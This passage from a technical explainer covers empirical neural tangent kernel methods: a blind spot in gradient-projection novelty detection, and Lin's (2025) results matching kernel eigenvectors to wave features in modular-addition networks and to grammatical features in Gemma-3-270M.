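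However, a gradient can lie entirely within the training directions even when the input is far from the data. In the linear regression, the query (100, 0, 100) is 100 times the first training input, so its projection is very long and the query would look familiar. Dividing the projection's length by the gradient's would remove the effect of size, but the query would still look familiar. A detector that uses the projection to find new directions can therefore miss extreme values in old ones.

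### Known features in the kernel's eigenvectors

Researchers can also look for particular features in the kernel. An eigenvector of the Gram matrix assigns a number to each example, and a feature such as "the next word is a noun" assigns each example a 1 or 0, so the two can be compared. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues match features that a model is known to use. When the kernel stays nearly constant during training, the network fits the patterns in these eigenvectors first. The kernels of Lin's models did not stay nearly constant, so the link to features was a conjecture to test.

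The first two models learned to add two numbers modulo 29. Earlier research had found that such networks represent each number m by waves such as cos(2πkm/29), then combine these into waves that depend on the sum of the two numbers. Lin measured how closely groups of eigenvectors covered the same directions as these waves. The third column gives the score for a perfect match.

| Model and eigenvectors | Features | Perfect score | Score | Random directions |
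|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer, first 56 | Waves in the first number | 28 | 27.54 | 1.83 |
| Network with one hidden layer, next 56 | Waves in the sum | 28 | 26.53 | 1.80 |
| Transformer, unembedding layer, first 5 | Waves in the sum | 4 | 3.97 | 0.14 |

The Transformer uses only a few wave frequencies, which vary between training runs, and the eigenvectors matched the ones that this run had used.

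The match in the first row was already present before training, so it does not show that the network learned anything. The inputs encode the two numbers in a way that makes the first-layer kernel zero unless two examples share a number in the same position, and this automatically produces waves. The match with waves in the sum of the two numbers is much better evidence of learning. It was small at the start and grew during training, fastest at about the time when the network began to succeed on new sums, after it had already fitted all its training examples. The predictions can be written as the same sum over training examples before and after this transition, but the kernel has changed to reflect the rule.

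Lin then examined Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, using 1,024 short passages from children's stories. The features were eight parts of speech and six other grammatical properties, such as past tense, of the next word the model predicted. For each feature, Lin used half the passages to choose the best of 25 eigenvectors from each of the 18 layers, then tested it on the other half. The score is the probability that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The baseline was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the model's activations vary most.

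| Feature of the predicted word | Kernel eigenvector | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Determiner, such as "the" | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eigenvectors did better on 13 of the 14 features, all except third person, though some differences were very small. The kernel may have had an advantage because it uses gradients of the model's output, and the features describe the word the model predicted.

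The results are correlations, as Lin acknowledges, so they do not establish that the model uses these directions to predict the next word. Testing that would require changing the model along one of these directions and checking whether its grammar changes as expected.
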